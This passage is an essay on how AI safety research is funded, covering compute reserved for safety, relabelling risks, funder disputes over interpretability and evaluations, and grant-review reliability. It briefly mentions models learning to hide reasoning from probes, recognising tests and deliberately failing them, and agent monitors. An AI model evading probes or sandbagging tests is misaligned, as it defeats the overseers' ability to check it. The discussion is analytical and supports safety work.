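Published papers may also be becoming less representative of company research. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined empirical papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. It suggests that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds. If so, they differ from the rest of company research.

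### Commercial pressure and access to models

Critics say that companies steer their safety teams towards work that helps sell products. Strauss and colleagues argue that business incentives increasingly shape what companies study, that research teams have become closely tied to product teams, and that companies keep more of their findings internal. They found that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance and legal liability.

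The figure for universities was 6%, though, so commercial pressure can explain only a small part of that neglect. Strauss and colleagues are also mainly concerned with harm from products already in use. A funder who worries about losing control of far more capable systems might welcome companies' focus on alignment, but would ask whether they are studying the parts of it that have no commercial value.

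The critics have a stronger case when it comes to evaluations. A company that designs its own safety tests can make them easy to pass while appearing rigorous. Delaney and colleagues point out that paying an outside firm does not fully solve this, because the firm may win more business by setting easier tests. They think governments and philanthropists should fund evaluations even if companies are already doing a lot of them. A funder therefore has reason to pay for a second team when the first works for the company being tested, even if the first team is sincere.

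The usual reply is that safety research needs the newest models, which only companies have. Open Philanthropy made a similar argument in 2017, when it expected industry labs to be essential for creating a good environment for technical safety research. Strauss and colleagues' own evidence supports this argument. Only companies have the records of how people use their models, safety incident reports, the data used to shape a model's behaviour and internal test results.

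How well the need for access justifies working inside a company depends on the project. A team studying how agents behave on a company's internal systems needs to be inside the company or have its permission, but a team developing better interpretability methods often doesn't. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research can use smaller models and suits universities well. An applicant who wants to develop these methods inside a company therefore needs a better reason than access.

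Outsiders can also get access without becoming employees. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that it plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and let them see much of what its internal risk teams see. That would weaken the case for leaving such work to company staff, provided the evaluators can publish conclusions the company dislikes.

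### Reserving computing power for safety

So far the safety label has affected only reputations and grants. Some proposals would reserve a share of a company's computing power for research with that label.

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. The amount was fixed, so its share of the company's total compute would shrink as the company grew. If total compute quadrupled every year, the pledge would amount to only 5% of it after one year and about 0.3% after three. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible, called Superalignment, in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, said he would continue the work at Anthropic.

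Anthropic has since published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported the company's warning that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the figure does not measure its total safety effort. The caveat is fair, because a team of 50 people reading transcripts might use hardly any chips. For the same reason, requiring a minimum share of compute for safety would reward experiments that use a lot of compute over equally good ones that use little.

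AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 proposal from a group that forecasts AI progress, calls for the US government to set such a minimum. Companies would have to spend perhaps 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities research. The safety share would start at around 5%, so that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capabilities instead. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute alone, so it would meet even that starting level only if research and development took at least 83% of the company's total compute.

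IFP, a think tank, suggests a looser version. If automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk, the government would encourage companies to move resources from it to wider use of AI or to research on making the automation safer.

### Who gives up the compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models where the extra compute should come from. A company starts with 50% of its compute going to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In the model, moving at full speed from an AI that can fully automate coding to one that beats top human experts at nearly everything takes 18 months. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that humans lose control of AI during that time, while limiting the losses to customers and delaying no milestone by more than a year.

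Safety research builds up knowledge, and this knowledge reduces all later danger. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns:

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½√(s / 5%)

where s is the share of compute spent on safety. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Capabilities research has diminishing returns too, so halving its share delays the finish from 18 months to about 22.

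If customers may lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months, their share of compute can fall from 45% to about 35%, and safety's share can rise to 14.8%. Learning becomes ½ + ½√(14.8/5) = 1.36 times as fast, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the company spends more of the safety compute early, when customers have less to lose and the knowledge gained can still be used against most of the danger, the chance falls to 51%. If the chance starts at 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

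The 75% figure is a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan presents the results as conditional on it. The comparison between sources of compute depends less on that figure. Taking compute from capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also delays the finished AI and its services. That delay causes a large loss if the chips used for research can serve customers as soon as the research is done. In the baseline, customers are the better source of compute if they will end up with more than 63.5% of it. Below that share, capabilities research should contribute as well.

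Extra safety compute should come from capabilities research if that research already takes more than 64% of compute, because cutting it then causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that the extra compute should come from capabilities research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

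Gan also considers a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Across ten versions of the model in which safety work has no effect on capabilities, a fixed rule does almost as well as a rule chosen with full knowledge. At the 11.5% budget, the difference in the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points. When safety work can also speed up capabilities, the largest difference is 5.9 points if customers can use the freed chips at once. Learning whether this spillover exists would remove that difference, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. The spillover means that less time and fewer services are lost to safety research, so a regulator who knew about it would have required more.

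In the model, the regulator benefits most from learning how much safety research advances capabilities as a side effect, which funders find hard to measure.

### Defining and checking "safety research"

In the model, the regulator can see how the company uses its compute, and the company has no interests of its own. A real company would gain by calling some of its capabilities research safety research.

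Suppose the regulator in the example takes compute from customers and tells the company to raise its safety share from 5% to 14.8%, but the company relabels some model training as safety work and leaves its real safety work at 5%. The compute taken from customers then goes to capabilities research, which now has nearly 60% of the total and, by the model's formula, runs about 9% faster at any given stage.

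Telling training apart from serving customers is fairly easy, since cloud providers can see the difference, but separating alignment research from capabilities research is harder. Classifying research by team would give companies a reason to move engineers into the safety department. A regulator who instead used the 11 topics above would have to accept human-feedback training that mainly makes a chatbot more useful. Testing general capability before and after a project could expose some of this, with the limits already described for judging research by its measured effect.

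Some safety work, such as monitoring AI agents, isn't research. Anthropic's real-time monitoring system covered more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of the actions, according to IT之家. A company could reasonably ask for credit for such monitoring, but if the rule allowed it, the company could meet its minimum by running more agents, and therefore more monitors, without learning anything new about safety.

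Companies do not yet keep the records that an auditor would need. Gan notes that Anthropic's 6% figure relied on "best-effort labels" for a single week, and that the company manages its compute as one pool without assessing each workload. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for independent auditors and board oversight of their controls but does not set a share for safety research.

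The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more than regulators do and most research is probably a mixture of the two. It would instead let anything count as safety research if the company published the results and nearly all the code. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat.

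This is a clever way to remove the incentive to relabel, but it has drawbacks. Researchers may avoid using the company's production code because publishing would reveal it, and their results would then be less relevant to the real models. Some defences also work better if attackers cannot read about them. The proposal therefore lets researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold details, but requires the auditors to ensure that any capabilities progress is published. This still removes the incentive to relabel, but it also makes the progress available to every developer in the world.

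Safety research done in good faith would also advance capabilities under this plan. For its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute reserved for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. Since the plan leaves only 5% for capabilities research, half of the remaining capabilities progress would come from compute labelled as safety.

As an alternative to publishing, the group would let independent auditors check that the compute goes to safety research and estimate what any capabilities insights would be worth to the company. The government would then adjust the minimum accordingly. This is much closer to what a careful grantmaker tries to do, though the auditors would have better access to the facts.

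Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside AI safety nonprofits. Instead of inspecting each experiment, the regulator would have to decide which nonprofits qualify. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with a mission to build safe AI and a large grant from a safety funder, but most of its work was on making AI more capable.

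## Where funders disagree about the same research

Two funders that both want to keep advanced AI from escaping human control disagree about funding interpretability research. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy marked practical uses of interpretability as one of its favourite areas. An anonymous grantmaker who distributes a private donor's money wrote in *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* (2026) that interpretability is "mostly harmful to fund".

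Their lists differ in many other ways. The grantmaker is mostly unenthusiastic about evaluations and AI control, although tests of control were among Open Philanthropy's favourites. The grantmaker wants to fund theory ambitious enough that it might apply to strongly superintelligent systems. But funders with opposed lists do not always make opposing grants. The grantmaker also likes some of the work at Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant.

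### The ordering argument

Open Philanthropy noted that researchers had found few cases where interpretability did better than "black-box" methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. It took this as a reason to fund work on realistic tasks, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave or removing dangerous knowledge from it. Schmidt Sciences later took a similar approach in its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, which offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models.

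The grantmaker objects that interpretability has an "ordering problem", meaning that researchers will understand networks well enough to make them much more powerful before they understand them well enough to align them. An engineer can improve a network after understanding one part of it, such as a component that wastes computing power. To trust a superintelligent network, people might have to know that no part of it is pursuing a hidden goal, which requires understanding nearly all of it. If so, interpretability may help with alignment too late, after it has already advanced capabilities.

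Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a milder version of the argument in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if it ever succeeded enough to matter, it would produce serious capabilities gains "before it saves us". He still supported the research, but concluded that researchers would eventually have to keep some of it private. A funder who accepts the ordering argument could therefore attach conditions to a grant instead of refusing to make one.

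The small effect of interpretability research on capabilities so far is only mildly reassuring. A commenter in the discussion *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* argued that understanding a network helps people align it roughly as much as it helps them improve it. On this view, today's tools are safe because they reveal little, which is also why they hardly help with alignment. The commenter compared the theory of neural networks to quantum mechanics, which can't be neatly separated into the parts used for bombs and those used for reactors.

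The grantmaker makes an exception for the work of a researcher called Lucius, which might produce critical insights. Lucius, presumably the same person, said in the 2023 discussion that alignment probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that this understanding would carry a high risk of massive capabilities gains. The exception therefore makes sense only if the insights would be valuable enough to justify that risk.

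One commenter answered the ordering argument with a point about field size that a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund also made. Because interpretability is a tiny field, the commenter argued, sharing its results should help alignment proportionally more. That holds for an average result, but the ordering argument is about rare discoveries with very large effects.

Another commenter thought that interpretability would improve through thousands of small changes to widely used software, as cars and guns did, rather than through one great insight. They would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. This is a good trade only if looking inside a model is enough to find and fix what is wrong with it.

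Amodei's argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) depends on researchers succeeding at interpretability before models become overwhelmingly powerful, which he considers a real possibility. He runs a company that builds such models, so he has an interest in concluding that development can continue, though he also knows more than most people about how the research is going.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* to find out whether understanding models makes them safer. They think it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the most important failures that behavioural tests miss.

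### When interpretability improved a model

Interpretability research has helped engineers design a better language model, at least on a small scale. Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each piece of a text with the pieces before it. State space models instead keep a running summary as they read. This takes less computation for long texts, but in 2022 these models were worse than Transformers at modeling language.

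In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason using earlier work on "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that find a previous occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Interpretability researchers had argued that this skill accounts for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Fu and colleagues tested models for the skill with artificial tasks. In one, a model reads a string of symbols in which a special marker appears twice, and has to recall what followed the marker the first time. A small network with attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%.

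The team then designed a new layer, H3, that could remember symbols and compare them. It scored 100% on the same task and also lowered perplexity on real text, which means the model predicted the text better.

| Small model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Older state space models | 24.9 and 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Older state space model with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

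The hybrid with H3 beat the Transformer by 1.0, but a hybrid with an older layer beat it by 0.8, so most of that lead came from mixing the two designs. The drop from 24.0 to 21.0 in the models without attention is better evidence that the interpretability result helped. Such cases seem to have been rare at the time. A commenter on Soares's post had seen only two papers in which interpretability led to capabilities advances in language models, both from the same lab.

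A more recent project used interpretability in the training itself. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, wanted a language model to invent fewer facts. Their method had four steps:

- A probe of the model's internal activity finds the factual claims in an answer.
- Another probe estimates whether each claim is invented.
- The model reconsiders the suspicious claims, and keeps, retracts or corrects each one.
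- Further probes score its retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning trains the model to get higher scores.

The trained model was 58% less likely to invent facts when it ran together with the probes and chose the best of 32 attempted corrections. Only ten of those 58 points came from the model itself inventing less. The rest came from correcting claims and inserting the corrections into the text as the model wrote it.

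Results on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so the project would pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's test for capabilities externalities. But the technique could be useful far beyond this problem, and Prasad and colleagues present it as a way to train models on other tasks that are hard to check. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and code because a program can check the answers cheaply. Using the probes was about 90 times cheaper than having a larger model check each correction with a web search.

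*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a future in which developers choose what a model learns from each training example. If an example contains mathematics written in pirate speech, the model could learn the mathematics and ignore the pirate speech. Goodfire intends this to serve both capabilities and alignment, because it expects training to become more efficient and models to be better aligned.

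Critics in the discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability* worry that such training will ruin interpretability as a safety tool. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects unwanted reasoning, the model may learn to carry out the same reasoning in a form the probe misses. To address this, Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. It reports that the probe could still detect invented facts in the trained model, and suggests using some interpretability methods for training and different ones for testing. The result is encouraging, but a deceptive model would be a much harder test, because a model that invents a fact is probably not trying to hide anything.

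A supporter and an opponent of interpretability could accept all of this evidence, because they differ more on what the research has to achieve. One of Open Philanthropy's two motivating scenarios concerns agents of roughly human ability. In that scenario, a probe that catches an agent cheating is worth funding even if a much smarter agent could evade it. By contrast, the grantmaker considers unaligned superintelligence by far the largest danger and expects it to be a near-certain catastrophe if alignment theory stays anywhere near its current level, so it sees little value in a partial method. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how hard alignment is. It also depends on how much time is available. Open Philanthropy thought there might be enough for fundamental research to produce results, even though such research often takes many years or decades.

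### Why funders pay for harder tests

The same funders also disagree about evaluations. Experts are divided on what AI will soon be able to do, and some companies and governments have responded with "if-then commitments". For example, a developer might promise to pause training if a model reaches a certain level of ability before the necessary safeguards are ready. These commitments depend on evaluations that can measure that ability.

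In its 2025 call for better tests, Coefficient Giving complained that leading models had already reached or come close to the top score on some existing ones. An easy test can help rule out a danger, because a model that fails it probably lacks the dangerous ability. The foundation also wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger, where a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could do serious harm. It expected such tests to require tasks that take world-class experts days or more.

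A test like this can become a training target in two ways. If its problems leak into the training data, a model may memorise the answers and score well without having the ability. The foundation's criteria therefore include private problems and a comparison between scores on public and private ones. A developer can also train the model on new problems of the same kind, which raises the score by making the model more capable. Private problems do not prevent this, because the developer only needs to know roughly what the test measures.

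Some features of a good test also make it good training material. The foundation preferred partial credit to pass or fail, and wanted tasks that give the model feedback as it works. Both also help reinforcement learning, since a model that always scores zero has nothing to learn from. The foundation acknowledged this problem elsewhere in the call, where it invited guidance on "avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets".

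### FrontierMath and its sponsor

The foundation cited FrontierMath as one example of a suitably hard test. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a researcher several hours. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced it in November 2024, when leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

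The details came out in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI had needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

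OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development, and nobody has shown otherwise, but outsiders could not easily check. A company can also use a test to improve its product without training on the problems. For example, it could train ten versions of a model, run the test on all of them and develop the best one further. A company with the solutions can do this privately as often as it likes.

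Epoch AI had approached several other potential funders before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, but it is not known who they were or why they did not pay. If a foundation refuses to fund a test because developers might optimize for it, a developer may pay instead. When OpenAI paid, it got the answers and a say over what the public learned. It also commissioned harder problems afterwards, so it wanted such tests whether or not a charity paid for them. That makes the counterfactual effect of a philanthropic benchmark on capabilities smaller, and gives funders a reason to pay to keep benchmarks independent of developers.

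Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and that OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the benchmark. If an answer key is wrong, a correct solution scores zero, so a test meant to warn people may make a model look weaker than it is.

### What a warning is worth

The grantmaker accepts that evaluations can give warnings but argues that they cannot solve the problem of misaligned superintelligence. The post adds that the evaluations field has far too much money, that its work has the notable side effect of advancing capabilities, and that evaluations have trouble with models' situational awareness. It gives METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, as an example of what the grantmaker mostly does not want to fund.

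Situational awareness is a serious problem for tests of how a model tends to behave, since the model may recognise the test. It matters less for tests of ability, since a model cannot solve a hard task just by knowing it is being tested. But a model can fail on purpose, and Coefficient Giving's call invited research on detecting that.

No test makes a model safe by itself, but a developer who sees the result could fix the fault, or a government could delay the next model. The grantmaker wants to delay superintelligence and to fund work that communicates how serious the situation is, and an alarming test result could do both. Someone who shared the grantmaker's pessimism about alignment could therefore still support evaluations if they expected governments to act on the results. The dispute is mainly about what effects evaluations would have, in particular whether more people would use a hard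 test as a warning or as a target.

### Predicting new capabilities

Besides tests of what models can do today, Coefficient Giving wanted to fund research on predicting what they will do next, for example by using cheaper, simpler tests to predict dangerous abilities. A government could use such a forecast to prepare, but a company could also use it to try ten training methods on small models and spend its money only on the one likely to do best at full size.

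In early 2025 this area came first in a ranking of research priorities. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, including the first authors of key papers in each area, and 53 took part. Respondents chose the subjects they knew and rated areas from 1 to 5 on two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
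- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the average scores for importance and tractability to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. The area called "emergence and task-specific scaling patterns", which covers forecasting new abilities as models grow, scored 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, giving it a promise score of 21.25.

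Only three people had rated its importance and only four had rated its tractability. If one of the three had given it a 3 for importance instead of a 5, the total would have been about 18.4 and the area would have dropped to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional. Because the survey was anonymous, they could not check whether people favoured their own fields.

One respondent worried that the dual-use capabilities this research would make possible could offset its safety benefits, and suggested helping independent researchers and academic labs work with the newest models. This would give people outside the companies more of the expertise, but companies could still use whatever those researchers published. The dispute is again about effects, because companies and safety researchers would receive the same forecast and nobody knows which group would gain more from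 it.

Neither statement in the survey mentions capabilities. Respondents could consider side effects when judging importance, but they weren't asked to, so an area could rank first despite large side effects on capabilities. The grantmaker would probably be more cautious, having warned that "science of ML" theory with no clear path to aligning superintelligence could speed up capabilities without enough benefit to alignment.

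The survey also seems to contradict the grantmaker on evaluations. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas were about better tests of dangerous abilities, and O'Brien and colleagues concluded that such tests had too little money, while the grantmaker thinks they have far too much. Part of the difference comes from the survey's question. A test of whether AI can help make a biological weapon is clearly relevant to a harm that could kill more than 100 people, but it does little to align a superintelligence. The survey's two-year limit also counts against the long-term theory that the grantmaker prefers. "Validating and applying interpretability methods", which is close to Open Philanthropy's favourite area, came thirteenth.

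### Changing one belief

A funder's verdict can depend heavily on one belief, as an invented example shows. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in eight years without a large interpretability programme. The programme would start to speed up AI progress after two years and produce methods good enough to align dangerous AI after six. If progress is 20% faster from year two, the remaining six years of progress take 6 / 1.2 = 5 years, and dangerous AI arrives in year seven. The methods are ready a year earlier, so the programme looks worth funding.

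Suppose also that a hard benchmark brings dangerous AI one month closer by giving developers a target, but has a 20% chance of producing a warning that leads governments to delay dangerous AI by 12 months. The average delay from the warning is then 2.4 months. The table keeps both projects the same and changes one belief at a time.

| Project | Belief | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | As above | Methods ready in year 6, dangerous AI in year 7 | Fund |
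| Interpretability | Less time: dangerous AI was due in 5 years, not 8 | Methods in year 6, dangerous AI in year 4.5 | Reject |
| Interpretability | Harder alignment: the methods take 7.5 years, not 6 | Methods in year 7.5, dangerous AI in year 7 | Reject |
| Interpretability | Larger side effect: progress is 60% faster, not 20% | Methods in year 6, dangerous AI in year 5.75 | Reject |
| Benchmark | As above | 2.4 months gained, 1 lost | Fund |
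| Benchmark | Governments are less responsive: a 5% chance of delay, not 20% | 0.6 months gained, 1 lost | Reject |

If the methods take 7.5 years, they would have been ready before the original date of year eight, and they come too late only because the programme brought that date forward. This is the ordering argument in its strongest form. In practice, unfinished methods may help somewhat, and a single grant has a much smaller effect than a whole programme, so the change from good to bad would be more gradual.

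A commenter on the grantmaker's post argued that funders have to work out how far to defer to one another. The example also suggests that this should depend on why the other funder rejected a project. If another funder turned down an interpretability project because its method had failed in an earlier trial, the rejection is evidence about the project. But if that funder turned it down because they expect dangerous AI within five years, a funder who expects it later learns almost nothing about the project.

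## How well grantmakers judge, and the safeguards they can add

Hardly anyone knows how often AI safety funders have been right about their grants, though other funders would like to know this when deciding how far to trust their verdicts. In 2023, Linch, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, would not promise a donor that the fund did more good than harm. Linch also admitted that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants very well. The managers were working on this, but could not yet list their ten worst grants or estimate the damage.

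### Funders' records of their own mistakes

Linch doubted that anything people do for the long-term future could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of turning out well, but said these figures were very rough. Another commenter listed ways a grant for alignment research could backfire. It might draw good researchers into a dead end, make a company confident enough to push capabilities further, or prevent a small accident that would have alarmed governments. The commenter still favoured funding promising alignment research, arguing that without it capabilities would almost certainly win the race.

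Linch's answer to these odds was to make many bets. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. If the results are independent, the good outweighs the harm about 97% of the time. If every grant depends on the same belief about AI, they all succeed or fail together, and the chance falls to 60%. A single grant that does 30 units of harm would also outweigh the expected gain of 20 units. Linch thought the grants' results were highly correlated, though not perfectly, and that one or a few grants could well dominate the total. If so, a fund's record depends more on its worst grants than on its typical ones.

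Sempere (2021), an outsider, looked up what the Long-Term Future Fund's early grantees had gone on to do in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. Sempere used public information and contacted few people, which kept the workload small. A more detailed version stayed private, partly because a wrong judgment could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. This method can show whether a grantee finished a paper, but it would rarely show whether a company used the paper to build a stronger model.

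A later post, *Review of Past Grants*, criticized EA Funds for publishing reports on what it funded but few on the results. It cited a $100,000 grant in 2022 for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. An EA Funds grantmaker has agreed that there should be more public evaluation, but said the work they had commissioned was disappointing. No public list of the Long-Term Future Fund's harmful grants seems to have appeared before the fund closed.

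The same grantmaker had lost enthusiasm for speculative advocacy grants because progress reports rarely showed that they worked. So grantmakers do learn from some failures. But grantees write those reports, and they write about what they were trying to do. A team that accidentally sped up capabilities may not know it, and has little reason to mention it if it does.

Funders could learn more if they wrote down predictions before making grants. Longview Philanthropy says it gives donors numerical predictions about the main outcomes of grants it recommends. A funder could do the same for side effects, for example by giving a 10% chance that a leading developer will use a grantee's method in a product within two years. If the funder made 50 predictions at 10%, about five should come true. If 15 did, the funder would know it was underestimating how easily safety research spreads.

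### Whether reviewers agree

A funder that cannot observe outcomes can still check whether its reviewers agree. If two reviewers give opposite answers to the same question, one of them is wrong, though reviewers who agree can both be wrong. Most of the evidence on reviewer agreement comes from medical research.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, imitated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as closely as they could. They had 43 reviewers score and criticise applications from the same set of 25. The reviewers did not agree about the quality of the applications in either their scores or their written comments. They also disagreed about how much a weakness should lower a score, despite having the same instructions. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants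 cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent across applications, so one might always treat three weaknesses as minor while another always treated them as fatal.

People have since cited this study as proof that grant review is arbitrary, but it had an important limitation. NIH had already funded all 25 applications, so they came from roughly the top 18%. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explain why this matters. Researchers usually measure agreement as reliability:

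reliability of one score = A / (A + B)

Reliability is A/(A + B), where A is the variance in the proposals' true quality and B is the variance in reviewers' scores for the same proposal. If A is 34 and B is 66, reliability is 0.34. If a researcher then keeps only the best proposals, which differ much less in quality, A might fall to 3. Reliability would then be 3/69, or about 0.04, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

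Erosheva and colleagues tested this on 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer. Averaging three reviewers' scores divides B by three, which raises the reliability to 34/(34 + 22), or 0.61, a level they consider good. Among only the best-rated two-thirds of the applications, their estimate of reliability fell to zero. NIH's reviewers can apparently tell weak proposals from strong ones but struggle to rank the strong ones.

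Other evidence is less favourable. In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had turned down, and agreement was still low. The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covered 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review. The funders would need eight to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

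Some obvious remedies did not help much. Specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, though the researchers had expected them to agree more. The specialists may have noticed more things worth arguing about, or had the hardest applications. Correcting for each reviewer's usual severity would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%, so differences in strictness were not the main problem. Reviewers with more responsibility for an application disagreed about 6% less, so time and effort may help a little.

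Discussion can produce agreement without making the result more reliable. The imitation NIH review also included panel meetings, and *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, so another panel would probably have reached a different view.

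Reviewers' scores also predict results poorly. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed 102,740 funded grants with scores in the top 20%. The scores poorly distinguished grants that led to highly cited papers from those that did not. Like the 2018 study, this one covers only strong applications, and citations are a crude measure of good science.

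Scientific reviewers, such as those at NIH, often see only the written application, while AI safety grantmakers can call an applicant's former colleagues. But usually only one or two people decide on an AI safety grant, so an unreliable judgment does more damage than it would if it were averaged with many others. Their question is also harder, because two grantmakers may agree that an interpretability project will succeed and still disagree about whether that would be good, whereas medical reviewers who disagree about a cancer study all want it to succeed.

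No AI safety funder seems to have published figures on how consistently its reviewers agree, so the NIH and Norwegian results are only a rough guide. They suggest that a second opinion is most useful on proposals that have already passed the first screening, because reviewers agree least about those. A funder short of staff could reserve extra reviewers for proposals with a large possible side effect, and have them write down their views before discussing them.

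### Written criteria or personal judgement

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a series of posts criticising how AI safety funders make decisions. The group had shut down for lack of money after several of these funders turned it down, so its head was not a neutral observer. The series is about governance grants, especially the balance between research and political advocacy, so it is weaker evidence about technical research, where programmes such as the Alignment Project do publish criteria.

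The critic had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, in which independent judges scored every application against a published list of criteria. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised, three for getting its clients health insurance and two for raising their incomes. The scores were public, so applicants could see why they had lost. By contrast, when Open Philanthropy rejected the Center for AI Policy, its letter mentioned the center's "counterfactual impact" and doubts about its "political aptitudes", but gave no scores and defined neither term. The critic also looked up the staff of five large AI safety funders and found almost nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation.

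Open Philanthropy published considerations for governance grants, including whether applicants were aware of the risks of their work and could decide how to respond. The critic complained that Open Philanthropy weighed these "holistically" and that the letter did not mention several of them. An applicant with a dual-use project would have the same trouble, because they could not tell from a list of considerations how much a capabilities externality counts against a good research plan.

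One grantmaker replied to the critic that applicants would game explicit targets, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff if the funder counted meetings. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles and so had no universal criteria. Small grants also leave little money for assessment procedures. The fund's average grant was about $40,000, compared with more than $5 million at GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for detailed analysis. Even a tenth of a $40,000 grant would pay for only a few days of assessment.

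Another grantmaker once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01% would score 100. The grantmaker later concluded that such estimates were very hard to get right. The calculation is even harder for dual-use research, because the funder has to subtract an uncertain harm from an uncertain benefit. If a project's benefit is between 50 and 150 micro-dooms and its harm is between 20 and 120, the net effect could be anything from +130 to −70.

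The critic thinks a rough estimate would still be better than none, and that grantmakers should be able to overrule a score if they explain why. This argument is more convincing than the comparison with homelessness services. A funder can count apartments, but the critic concedes that nobody can easily measure whether a paper on AI governance succeeded. A scoring system for AI safety might therefore mostly reward what is easy to count, such as citations, and an interpretability paper could earn many citations because it helped engineers build better models.

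The research on reviewers also suggests that written criteria would not make their judgments much more consistent. Three of the four Norwegian funders had used the same three criteria since 2019, and all four used a scale from 1 to 7, yet their reviewers still disagreed widely. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria to bring only small improvements.

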